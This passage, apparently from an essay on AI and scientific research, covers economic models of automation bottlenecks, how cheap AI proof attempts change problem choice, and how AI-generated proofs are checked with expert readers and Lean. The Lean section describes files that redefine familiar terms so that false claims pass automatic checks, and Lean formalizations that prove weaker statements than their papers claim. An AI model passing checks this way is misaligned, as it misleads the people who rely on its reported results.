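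This calculation holds every other input fixed. Benjamin Jones's laboratory would also spend the money it saved on other inputs, which at σ = 1/2 would raise the gain from about 2 percent to about 4 percent. Both gains are small because software's share is small. That share covers only the industry that publishes software, so counting programmers who work for banks or hospitals would raise the estimate. The value of σ matters more for a larger input. The two economists put cognitive labor at a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3, by 50 percent at σ = 1/2 and by nearly 240 percent at σ = 3/4.

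Jones and Tonetti base their choice of 0.3 partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits because the studies also pick up the effect of automating new tasks. They also cite the share of private business output that goes to owners of computers and other information technology. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on them.

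In the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that in research, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much growth came from automating new tasks rather than improving machines on tasks already automated. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving, they estimate that American private business would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar the two gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth lower, at around half. Either figure supports Benjamin Jones's view that the range of tasks matters most. But ChatGPT produced the estimate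 of which tasks businesses had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half that estimate, the estimated minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears.

The economists simulate a future economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The numbers have changed between drafts. In the February abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), output was 4 percent higher by 2040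 and 19 percent higher by 2060. In the May slides, growth in the fast case is 13 percent.

Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" that limits the effect of faster research on living standards. The slowest tasks hold back each field of research, and the slowest fields hold back the economy. For example, a hundredfold speed-up in mathematics would do little for a patient whose treatment depends on a clinical trial.

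### The critics

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumptions and data behind it. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and he predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show that AI has become general enough to learn almost any task. He thinks their model would produce his forecast under his own assumptions.

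He is probably right about that, since full automation makes growth explode in their model too. The dispute is over the last few percent of tasks. If machines did 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity and people did the other 5 percent, output would be only 3.6 times as high under the formula at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia at night. McCluskey replies that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that matter for growth.

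The second half of that reply is weaker than the first. As machine-made goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on whatever is still expensive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Benjamin Jones gives the example of restaurant meals, which have changed little in 50 years and now cost households more in total than computers do. If dementia care stayed scarce, it would take up a growing share of GDP and slow overall growth.

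In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) instead criticizes the model for leaving out ways an economy would adapt. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas come from a single pool and improve productivity across all tasks. Coey points out that the largest rewards go to whoever relieves a bottleneck, so inventors would concentrate on the tasks that hold growth back. He also suggests counting AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. Finally, the model assigns each task to either a machine or a person, but he notes that people often do a task jointly with AI, so better machines could raise human productivity on the bottleneck tasks themselves.

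Jones and Tonetti's paper answers some of Coey's objections. Their tasks are broad, and people can invent new ways of doing them. Farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The model treats such a change as a rise in productivity on an existing task. In their fast scenario, they also try to describe AI as a break with the past. Adding digital workers doesn't remove a bottleneck they can't work on. The objection about directed invention remains unanswered. It is Coey's strongest, because it implies that bottlenecks attract the effort that removes them. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

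Mathematics already offers an example of research reorganized around an abundant input. A mathematician who expects to spend years on a proof has to choose the problem very carefully. For its October release, OpenAI instead used many proof attempts in place of some of the judgment about which problems were within reach. The resulting manuscripts added to the work of reading results.

The critics' case is stronger for a single field of research than for the economy, because a field has fewer essential tasks. Mathematics can advance without kindergarten teachers or electricians. In the example where proving takes 40 percent of the budget, suppose AI also made half of the remaining work free. The maximum gain would rise from 2.78 times to 11 times at θ = −1, and from 1.67 times to 3.3 times under the fixed recipe. Both increases depend on how much of the work of choosing problems, checking proofs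 and explaining them AI can do.

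## Choosing which problems to solve

A mathematician who spends months on each attempt at a proof can make only a few dozen in a career, so lack of time rules out most questions before anyone considers how interesting they are. If a machine can make an attempt for a few hundred dollars, researchers can try almost any question. They then need enough good questions to choose from, and they have to decide which answers are worth having.

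### When an attempt costs almost nothing

Suppose a mathematics department could put a dollar value on solving each of three problems. A is a solid question, and an attempt at it has an even chance of success. B is a famous problem, and any attempt will probably fail. C is a minor puzzle, and an attempt will probably succeed. An attempt is worthwhile if the value of a solution times the chance of success exceeds the cost of trying.

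| Problem | Value of a solution | Chance of success | Expected value of an attempt | Net gain at $40,000 per attempt | Net gain at $500 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $49,500 |
| B | $1,000,000 | 2% | $20,000 | −$20,000 | $19,500 |
| C | $3,000 | 80% | $2,400 | −$37,600 | $1,900 |

If attempting a problem costs $40,000, slightly less than a typical mathematics paper, only A is worth trying. At $500, all three are worth it, as is almost any problem anyone can write down.

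But people still have to check and understand a solution. If that takes $5,000 of their time, a solution to a problem of value v is worth only v − $5,000, and the department should make an attempt only if the chance of success times (v − $5,000) exceeds the cost of trying. When trying is free, the chance of success no longer matters, and the department should try any problem for which v is more than $5,000. It should therefore try B despite the 2 percent chance of success, and skip C even if a machine would solve it for free.

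Estimating v is the hard part, and any ranking of problems by value will contain large mistakes. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, gives a famous example in *Math after AI*. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory and that nobody was likely to for many years. Number theory later led to public-key cryptography, which protects military as well as commercial messages.

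### The economics of guided search

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models this choice formally. Its main example is a search for a molecule that binds to a protein. If a molecule can include or leave out each of 30 building blocks, there are 2^30 candidates, more than a billion. A predictive model, which can be a chemist's intuition or an AI system, assigns each candidate a probability of success, q. A success is worth 1 and each test costs c. The best strategy is to test the candidates in descending order of q, stopping at the first success or when q falls below c.

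For example, let c be 0.05, and suppose a chemist judges that the best four candidates have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. The chemist tests at most three of them, because the fourth probability is below c. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.94, or 32 percent, and the search takes 2.5 tests on average. Now suppose an AI system is better at telling good candidates from bad ones, and its top three have probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02. The chemist then tests at most two, which raises the chance of success to 55 percent and reduces the average number of tests to 1.5.

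In this basic version every success is worth the same, so only the probabilities matter. When values differ, Agrawal and colleagues use a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. Each option gets a reservation price, the guaranteed payoff that would make the searcher indifferent about testing it. For an option worth v if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, the reservation price is v − c/q. The searcher should first test the option with the highest reservation price. If two options have the same expected value, the riskier one comes first, because a big early success would end the search.

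At $40,000 per attempt, the reservation price is $20,000 for A and minus $1 million for B. At $500, it is $99,000 for A and $975,000 for B, so B, the famous problem, now comes first. As c approaches zero, the reservation price approaches v, and the order of search becomes the order of value. Weitzman's rule is for someone who needs only one success, such as one working drug. A mathematics department wants to solve all its problems, but the order still matters if people can absorb only a few solutions a year.

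The result applies much better to mathematics than to chemistry. In mathematics, the test is an attempt at a proof, which has become cheap. In drug discovery, the test is an experiment, so the cost of a test, c, stays high and good predictions about what will work remain valuable.

The model also accounts for cases where researchers test an unlikely candidate because the result will improve their later predictions. Mathematicians have a similar motive when they work on a problem they don't expect to solve. A department that ranked problems only by the value of their answers would miss this benefit.

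### The supply of good problems

The best-documented collection of open problems is the online index of Erdős's questions that the mathematician Thomas Bloom created. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it held 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, 685 of them marked open. OpenAI's October 2026 run used almost four times as many problems as the whole index held then.

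A problem is marked "open" in such an index if nobody has told the editor about a solution. Erdős scattered his questions over many papers, and mathematicians have wasted time on problems that were already solved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote the GPT-5 report's chapter on these problems, list ten for which they found published solutions missing from the index. They also found notable partial progress on ten others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, one of those for which AI produced a proof in January 2026, had already appeared as an exercise in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

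In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) measured how common such defects are. In December 2025 they used an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think to attempt 700 problems that the index marked open. The agent checked its own answers in ordinary prose and discarded those it found flaws in. Human experts then graded 200 of the rest.

| Outcome | Answers |
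|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misread or misstated problem | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

The agent's mathematics was wrong in about two thirds of the graded answers. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem other than the one Erdős had meant to ask, for example because the wording in the index allowed a trivial solution. Feng and colleagues conclude that the 13 problems they did settle had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The count of five is also uncertain. They lowered it from six a week after publication, when they found that one solution was a rediscovery, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four.

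The agent is a year old, and newer models make fewer mathematical errors, but they do not fix badly worded questions. A stronger model may even be quicker to find the trivial answer that the wording allows, so the share of correct answers with no value could rise unless somebody corrects the lists of problems.

A well-posed open problem can still be unimportant. When AI began solving Erdős problems, Epoch AI asked in *FrontierMath* whether the problems mattered and how hard people had tried to solve them. Bloom has since tried to pick out the ones that matter. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which he and Adamczewski published in August 2026, narrowed 652 open problems to the 68 he considered the most interesting and difficult. Each of five AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 percent), at about $10,000 per solution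 if it used its whole budget.

That rate is a third of the 9.3 percent in OpenAI's October run. Bloom chose partly for difficulty, and by August AI had already solved many of the easier problems, so the gap doesn't show that important problems are three times as hard. The exercise is more informative about the supply of important problems. Bloom, an expert who knew the whole collection, put about one open problem in ten on the short list, and making that selection required expert judgment.

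### Whether AI can find the questions

If the stock of good problems is limited, AI might add to it. The largest test so far of how well AI picks its own questions comes from economics. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compares 912 AI-generated papers with 41 human-written papers from two leading journals, the American Economic Review and the American Economic Journal: Economic Policy. The AI-generated papers come from a University of Zurich project in which language models do everything from choosing a policy question to writing the manuscript.

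To judge the ideas separately from their execution, Li had a language model condense each abstract and introduction into 120 to 150 words covering the question, the planned method and the claimed contribution, but no results. Two other models, trained on thousands of past publication decisions, estimated the probability that each idea was "exceptional", meaning good enough for the top economics journals. The average was 47.1 percent for the human ideas and 16.5 percent for the AI ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then graded how well each full paper carried out its idea. The human papers averaged 4.38 out of 5 and the AI papers 3.84.

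The gap was 2.23 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread among papers) for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li attributes 71 percent of the overall difference in quality to ideas and 29 percent to execution. Dividing each gap by their sum, 3.13, gives the same percentages. They therefore compare the sizes of two gaps measured on different scales, and they don't imply that an AI system with better questions would close 71 percent of the gap between its papers and those in a good journal.

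The comparison also favors the human authors. Leading journals had selected their papers, whereas the AI papers were everything the project had produced. The models that judged the ideas had learned from the prestige of the journals that published earlier work, so they probably favored the kind of idea that prestigious journals accept. Part of the gap also comes from the Zurich system itself, which searches for policy changes that can serve as natural experiments. Difference-in-differences, a method that compares how outcomes changed in places a policy affected and places it didn't, is used in 74 percent of the system's papers but only 24 percent of the human ones. A system with other instructions might produce papers on more varied questions. The study dates from April 2026, so the models that wrote the papers are older than the current ones.

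When ideas are easy to generate, their average quality matters less because researchers can pursue only the best ones. One of the two judging models put 22.9 percent of the 912 AI ideas (about 209) in its top category, compared with 73.2 percent of the human ideas (about 30). If that judge were reliable, the project would have produced seven times as many exceptional ideas as the human sample, and the remaining task would be to find them among the 912. But the other judge was far stricter, giving the AI ideas an average probability of only 2 percent. The two judges agreed strongly on which ideas were better than others, so they could help rank the 912, but their scores don't show how many are exceptional.

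Human experts have trouble judging bare ideas too. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed up an experiment in which reviewers had rated AI ideas for research on language models as more novel than ideas from experts. They recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each an AI or a human idea, and had them spend over 100 hours carrying it out. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, so the AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can propose. It's better evidence that a proposal can look original on paper and disappoint when carried out, which is also a reason to be careful with Li's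 scores for one-paragraph summaries.

According to Li, the main difficulty is having good ideas, but according to Tao and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), it is validating them. The two views are compatible if most AI ideas are mediocre, because many mediocre proposals make the good ones harder to find.

### Questions, concepts and theories

In mathematics, a good question often needs a concept that doesn't exist yet. David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, argues from his own career in *The fall of the theorem economy* that finding such concepts was the hard part. He considers one theorem in an unpublished paper his second-best result, though he says it is "shockingly easy to prove". The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. One of those definitions later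 helped him settle a classical conjecture in his field. That proof made his reputation, but he calls the version of himself who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the one who found the definitions.

Bessis thinks mathematics could reward theorems and neglect definitions only because the two usually came together. Anyone who solved a famous conjecture had almost certainly found a new idea on the way, so the proof was good evidence of one. An AI system can now supply the proof without the idea, so a proof is no longer good evidence. He quotes the Fields medalist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says that pure thought can't find the right ones. Mathematicians have to look for problems where progress requires a new concept. If machines solve those problems first, people may lose the occasions that used to lead them to new concepts.

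Machines may also be able to find concepts themselves. Barak writes in *Math after AI* that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". He thinks companies have concentrated on open problems because a solution is the most straightforward way to convince skeptics, which doesn't mean that solving them is the best use of AI. He gives no example of a theory that AI has built, so his argument is about what is possible in principle. Bessis could also be right, since his argument is about what used to be hard for people, and he admits that research isn't always like his example.

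Some evidence from the social sciences supports Barak, although people were still involved. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes a study by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan that started from the finding that a defendant's appearance predicts whether a judge orders detention before trial. Their algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and they asked people to name the difference between the original and altered pictures. People noticed that the altered faces were better groomed, as expected, and also fuller, which researchers looking through the photographs would probably not have thought of. In another study, Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan built a procedure that searches for choices that contradict an economic theory, so the algorithm supplies the surprising observation.

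In the mug-shot study, the machine found a pattern and people turned it into a research question. Agrawal and colleagues expect that human judgment will still be needed to decide which anomalies deserve attention. This expectation is partly an assumption, because their chapter treats judgment as the ability that will be hardest for AI to acquire over the next decade or so.

Tests of conjectures made by AI are still rare. In *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026), an AI workflow studied ten Erdős questions, nine of which already had answers. It looked for where a known proof uses each of its assumptions, then tried to weaken an assumption and see how much of the result still held. This produced new proofs, more general theorems, and conjectures that remain open. Mathematicians have long found new questions this way, and a machine can apply the method to thousands of theorems. But all ten investigations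 started from a question by Erdős, who was exceptionally good at choosing problems, so they show how AI can extend a good question, not whether it can find one. The best test of the new conjectures will be whether other mathematicians choose to work on them.

### Races and narrower choices

When AI can attempt proofs with little effort, researchers also behave differently toward each other. In a September comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Tao warned that good open problems are now "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. He wrote that even a rumor that somebody is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort that solves it before the original project reaches its full potential. Researchers then have a reason to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

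In the search model of Agrawal and colleagues, a researcher with competitors has a chance of being first equal to the chance of finding the answer multiplied by the chance that every rival has failed so far. Suppose a mathematician has a promising two-year project, and three AI companies hear a rumor about the problem and try it, each with a 60 percent chance of solving it within a week. The chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, so the mathematician's expected reward for being first falls by about 94 percent. Under the model, less crowded problems are better choices, but a team that can make attempts cheaply can compete on any problem it hears about, so secrecy offers better protection.

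The field can lose something too, not just the mathematician. In two years of work, a person might also have found new definitions and further questions, as Bessis did. A proof that arrives in a week settles the original question but may leave those undiscovered. This is the best reason to take the word "non-renewable" seriously. Mathematicians have always replaced the problems they solved, often with better ones, but the replacements came from people who had spent a long time on the old problems.

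Researchers who use AI may also crowd into the same topics. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6 percent narrower, probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws people toward established questions. That narrowing is small compared with the increase in output. Most of the AI-assisted papers used older machine-learning methods rather than language models, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

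Language models could narrow the choice of topics more directly, by recommending the same problems to everyone. In *AlphaIdeaBench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI systems that generate research ideas 100 machine learning tasks, each with a fixed budget. Half the tasks asked for a project based on a survey article that listed several open problems. The underlying language model largely determined which problem the proposal addressed. The surrounding software, which retrieves papers and criticizes drafts, mainly affected whether a proposal tackled one problem or combined several.

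All eight systems also rarely moved a question into a new setting. None averaged more than 1.87 out of 5 for this kind of novelty, although the AI judge's scores matched those of human reviewers less closely here than for new problems or methods. If thousands of researchers ask the same few models what to work on next, many will probably get the same answer. Using several different models would spread their choices more widely than adding new software to one model.

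## Checking that a result is correct

A correct proof and a subtly wrong one can look alike, and AI models write both fluently. Mathematicians can tell them apart by having experts read the argument or by having it translated into a formal proof that a computer can check. Reading is slow and lets some errors through. A formal proof removes nearly all errors of reasoning, but a person still has to make sure the computer checked the right theorem.

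### Reading by experts

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n, eventually staying below n raised to any fixed exponent above 1, such as n^1.01. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of points that exceed the limit. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, and they published a companion paper. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the results that AI companies have handled well, partly because other mathematicians have built on it.

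Few results can get that much attention. Five months later OpenAI released 372 results in one day, and having nine experts read each one would take more than 3,300 readings. Mathematicians were already short of readers before AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally check every result, so most people rely on theorems that somebody else has read.

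Readers also make mistakes, even on short proofs. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own unpublished research, each with a known proof of about five pages or less, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while people tried AI on the questions. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's answers were probably right, but changed its mind about one after the organizers published their comments and other mathematicians looked at the answers. Most of the experts who graded Google DeepMind's answers accepted six of them, but they disagreed about one.

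How much such mistakes matter depends on what share of the candidates are right. Suppose AI produces 10,000 candidate proofs and 10 percent are right. A careful reader accepts 95 percent of the right ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. The reader then accepts 950 right proofs and 450 wrong ones, so almost a third of the accepted results are wrong, even though the reader judges 95 percent of the proofs correctly.

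| Share of candidates that are right | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 90% | 8,550 | 50 | 0.6% |

The first row is close to the success rate that Tao reported for Erdős problems in March. As models improve, the success rate in mathematics moves toward the lower rows, and a reader who takes the same care becomes more reliable.

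A second reader helps too. If another person with the same error rates reads the 1,400 accepted proofs, they will accept about 902 correct ones and 22 wrong ones, so the share of wrong proofs falls from 32 percent to 2.4 percent. But this assumes that the two readers make unrelated mistakes, and experts will often miss the same well-hidden gap.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete Lean file about Euclid's theorem that the primes never run out:

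```
import Mathlib

theorem primes_never_end (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which human experts curate. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and much of what is taught in graduate school. The next line gives the theorem's name and, after the second colon, its statement: for any natural number n, there is a number p that is at least n and is prime. Everything after the symbol := is the proof.

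In this case the proof cites an existing Mathlib proof, a variant of Euclid's argument that multiplies all the numbers from 1 to n instead of a list of primes.

In Lean, a statement is a *type*, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof that some number has a property consists of a particular number and a proof that it has the property. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. People and AI models usually write short commands, which Lean expands into a full object called a proof term.

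A small program called the kernel then works out the type of the proof term and rejects the proof if that type doesn't match the statement. A false step produces a term of the wrong type, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *Lean*, their notes for an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms, and consider it a natural fit for AI.

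The kernel is software and can contain bugs. In August 2026 Lean's developers published accounts of several soundness bugs, errors that could let the kernel accept a proof of something false. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026) says AI agents are very good at finding such weaknesses. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a project with all of them. Anthropic's Claude, under heavy supervision, wrote one of the four and a proof that it is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, and the proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Still, a false theorem would now have to pass checks by several independently written programs.

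### What the kernel cannot check

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement says the same as the original problem. This property is called *statement fidelity*, and people have to judge it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The post's two lines of Lean look like this theorem, but they let a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

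That mistake is harmless in one respect, because a false statement has no proof and anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice something was wrong. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous. If the code required positive numbers but had "n = 3" where it should have "n ≥ 3", Lean would accept a proof that covered only the case n = 3, which Leonhard Euler dealt with in the eighteenth century.

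It's easy to judge the fidelity of a short statement whose terms are all in Mathlib. October's celebrated result about the zeta function can be stated in one line:

```
theorem zeta_strip (s : ℂ) (h : 7/8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

The zeta function is not zero at any complex number s whose real part (its horizontal position) is greater than 7/8. This covers the right-hand eighth of the strip, and the left-hand eighth follows because the zeros in the strip come in mirror-image pairs. The only oddity a reader needs to know about is at s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it a value of about −0.98 there. That isn't zero, so the statement still means what it should. An expert could check what the statement means in a few minutes, however long the proof is.

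For other theorems, the definitions are the hard part. Mathlib lacks several concepts needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and Xena reports that one attempt just to state the conjecture relies on more than 10,000 additional lines of code. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

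He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a group that exists, and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition broad enough to let in groups that don't belong, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

Lee (2026) also points out in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a formal proof establishes a statement relative to the axioms and assumptions it uses. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, even the theorem itself, and the placeholder "sorry" lets an author leave a step unproved. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, so a machine can catch both. Misleading definitions are harder to catch. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built small Lean files that appear to prove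 absurdities such as 2 + 2 = 5. The files that redefined a familiar term or symbol passed every automatic check, including one by a second kernel, and only a person reading the definitions could see what was wrong.

### The October release

People have given different figures for how much of OpenAI's October release came with formal proofs, mostly because they counted different things. The lowest figure comes from *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

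| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leech and colleagues, October | Results with a complete Lean proof, out of 372 | 42% (about 156) |
| Xena, November | Papers with some Lean code, out of 722 | About 45% (about 325) |
| Quanta Magazine, November | Results with a formal proof | About a third |

The rise from 42 to 45 percent therefore doesn't measure progress, although OpenAI promised to add formalizations as it obtained them. The Xena post also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, which is 40 percent of 722, not 45 percent. Perhaps some formal theorems serve more than one paper, but the post doesn't explain the difference.

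According to the post, the Lean code in about 38 of the 290 cases doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, an impressive result that falls short of the conjecture. Without those 38 cases, the release has about 252 theorems with relevant Lean code, or 35 percent of the number of papers, which is close to Quanta's third.

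Whichever count is right, more than half of the results in the release had no formal proof and depended on human readers to check them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it the construction that two other papers relied on. None of the three had Lean code. One concerned Weil classes, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, in an area where even stating theorems in Lean takes a great deal of work.

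OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers, or 0.4 percent, but this is a poor estimate of how many are wrong. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake that was found within a day, and errors in papers that no one has read don't lead to withdrawals. OpenAI withdrew the three papers instead of correcting them, but its repository has a procedure for revisions, so corrected versions may follow.

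The formalized papers need checking as well. Avigad and six colleagues, including Buzzard, say that many of the prose and Lean versions in the release differ in subtle or significant ways. In his own post, Buzzard says he has no reason to expect the formal proofs to fail any of his tests, but that in many cases nobody has run those tests yet. These statements are compatible, because a valid Lean proof doesn't establish the paper's theorem when the two versions differ, though the theorem may still be true.

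### What a formal check does to the error rate

In the example with 10,000 candidates, 1,000 are right. Suppose an AI system can turn 900 of these into Lean proofs and runs out of budget on the rest. Lean won't accept a wrong argument for a false theorem. But suppose that 2 percent of the 9,000 wrong candidates, or 180, come with a valid Lean proof of something other than what the paper claims. Lean then accepts 1,080 proofs, and a sixth of them don't prove what the paper claims.

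A person then compares each formal statement with the paper's claim. With the same error rates as before, they accept 855 of the 900 correct results and 9 of the 180 others.

| Method | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong | What people have to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert reader | 950 | 450 | 32% | 10,000 proofs |
| Lean only | 900 | 180 | 17% | Nothing |
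| Lean, then a person compares the statements | 855 | 9 | 1% | 1,080 statements |

All the remaining errors are about what the statement means. If reading a proof takes 20 hours and comparing a statement takes one, the combined method also cuts the experts' work from 200,000 hours to 1,080, or from about 100 working years to about half of one. However, it fails to accept 145 correct results instead of 50, though the 100 that the system couldn't formalize haven't been rejected, and people can still read them.

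One hour is reasonable for the zeta statement but far too little for the classification of finite simple groups. The 2 percent is also a guess, and nobody has published a measured value for research papers. The closest evidence is old and comes from answers written in prose rather than Lean. In the Gemini test on Erdős problems, most of the mathematically correct answers solved a problem other than the intended one. If a similar share of formal proofs proved something other than the intended statement, comparing statements would be the most valuable work left for human checkers.

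### The queue

When candidate results arrive faster than people can check them, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month and its referees can handle 100. If submissions double, the backlog grows by 100 papers a month. After a year it is 1,200 papers, and a new paper waits 12 months. After five years it is 6,000 papers, and the wait is five years. The backlog doesn't level off by itself. Either authors give up, the journal turns papers away unread, or referees spend less time on each paper and miss more errors.

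Delays start before submissions exceed capacity, because papers arrive irregularly and some take much longer to read than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in months, is 1 divided by the difference between monthly capacity and monthly submissions. With a capacity of 100 papers a month, the average is a tenth of a month (about three days) when 90 are submitted and a full month when 99 are.

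The best-documented queue is at arXiv, the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators decide whether a paper is suitable to post, but they don't check proofs. Even this lighter screening has come under strain. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

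On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited everyone to two submissions a month while it improves its procedures. Prachee Avasthi (2026) adds that nobody may have more than three submissions active at once, and that rejected papers count toward the limit. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education. Since October is a day longer, the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. One month isn't enough to tell whether the cap slowed growth. The cap doesn't limit the total, because 21,076 people submitting two papers each would reach October's number.

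Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time moderators have rather than how much science people are doing. That is true, but any bottleneck limits the pace of work in this way. Her objection is stronger against the form of the cap, which treats a prolific author's third good paper worse than a stranger's first bad one. But a rule that favored good papers would need people to judge them first, and there are too few people to do that.

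### When machines do the checking

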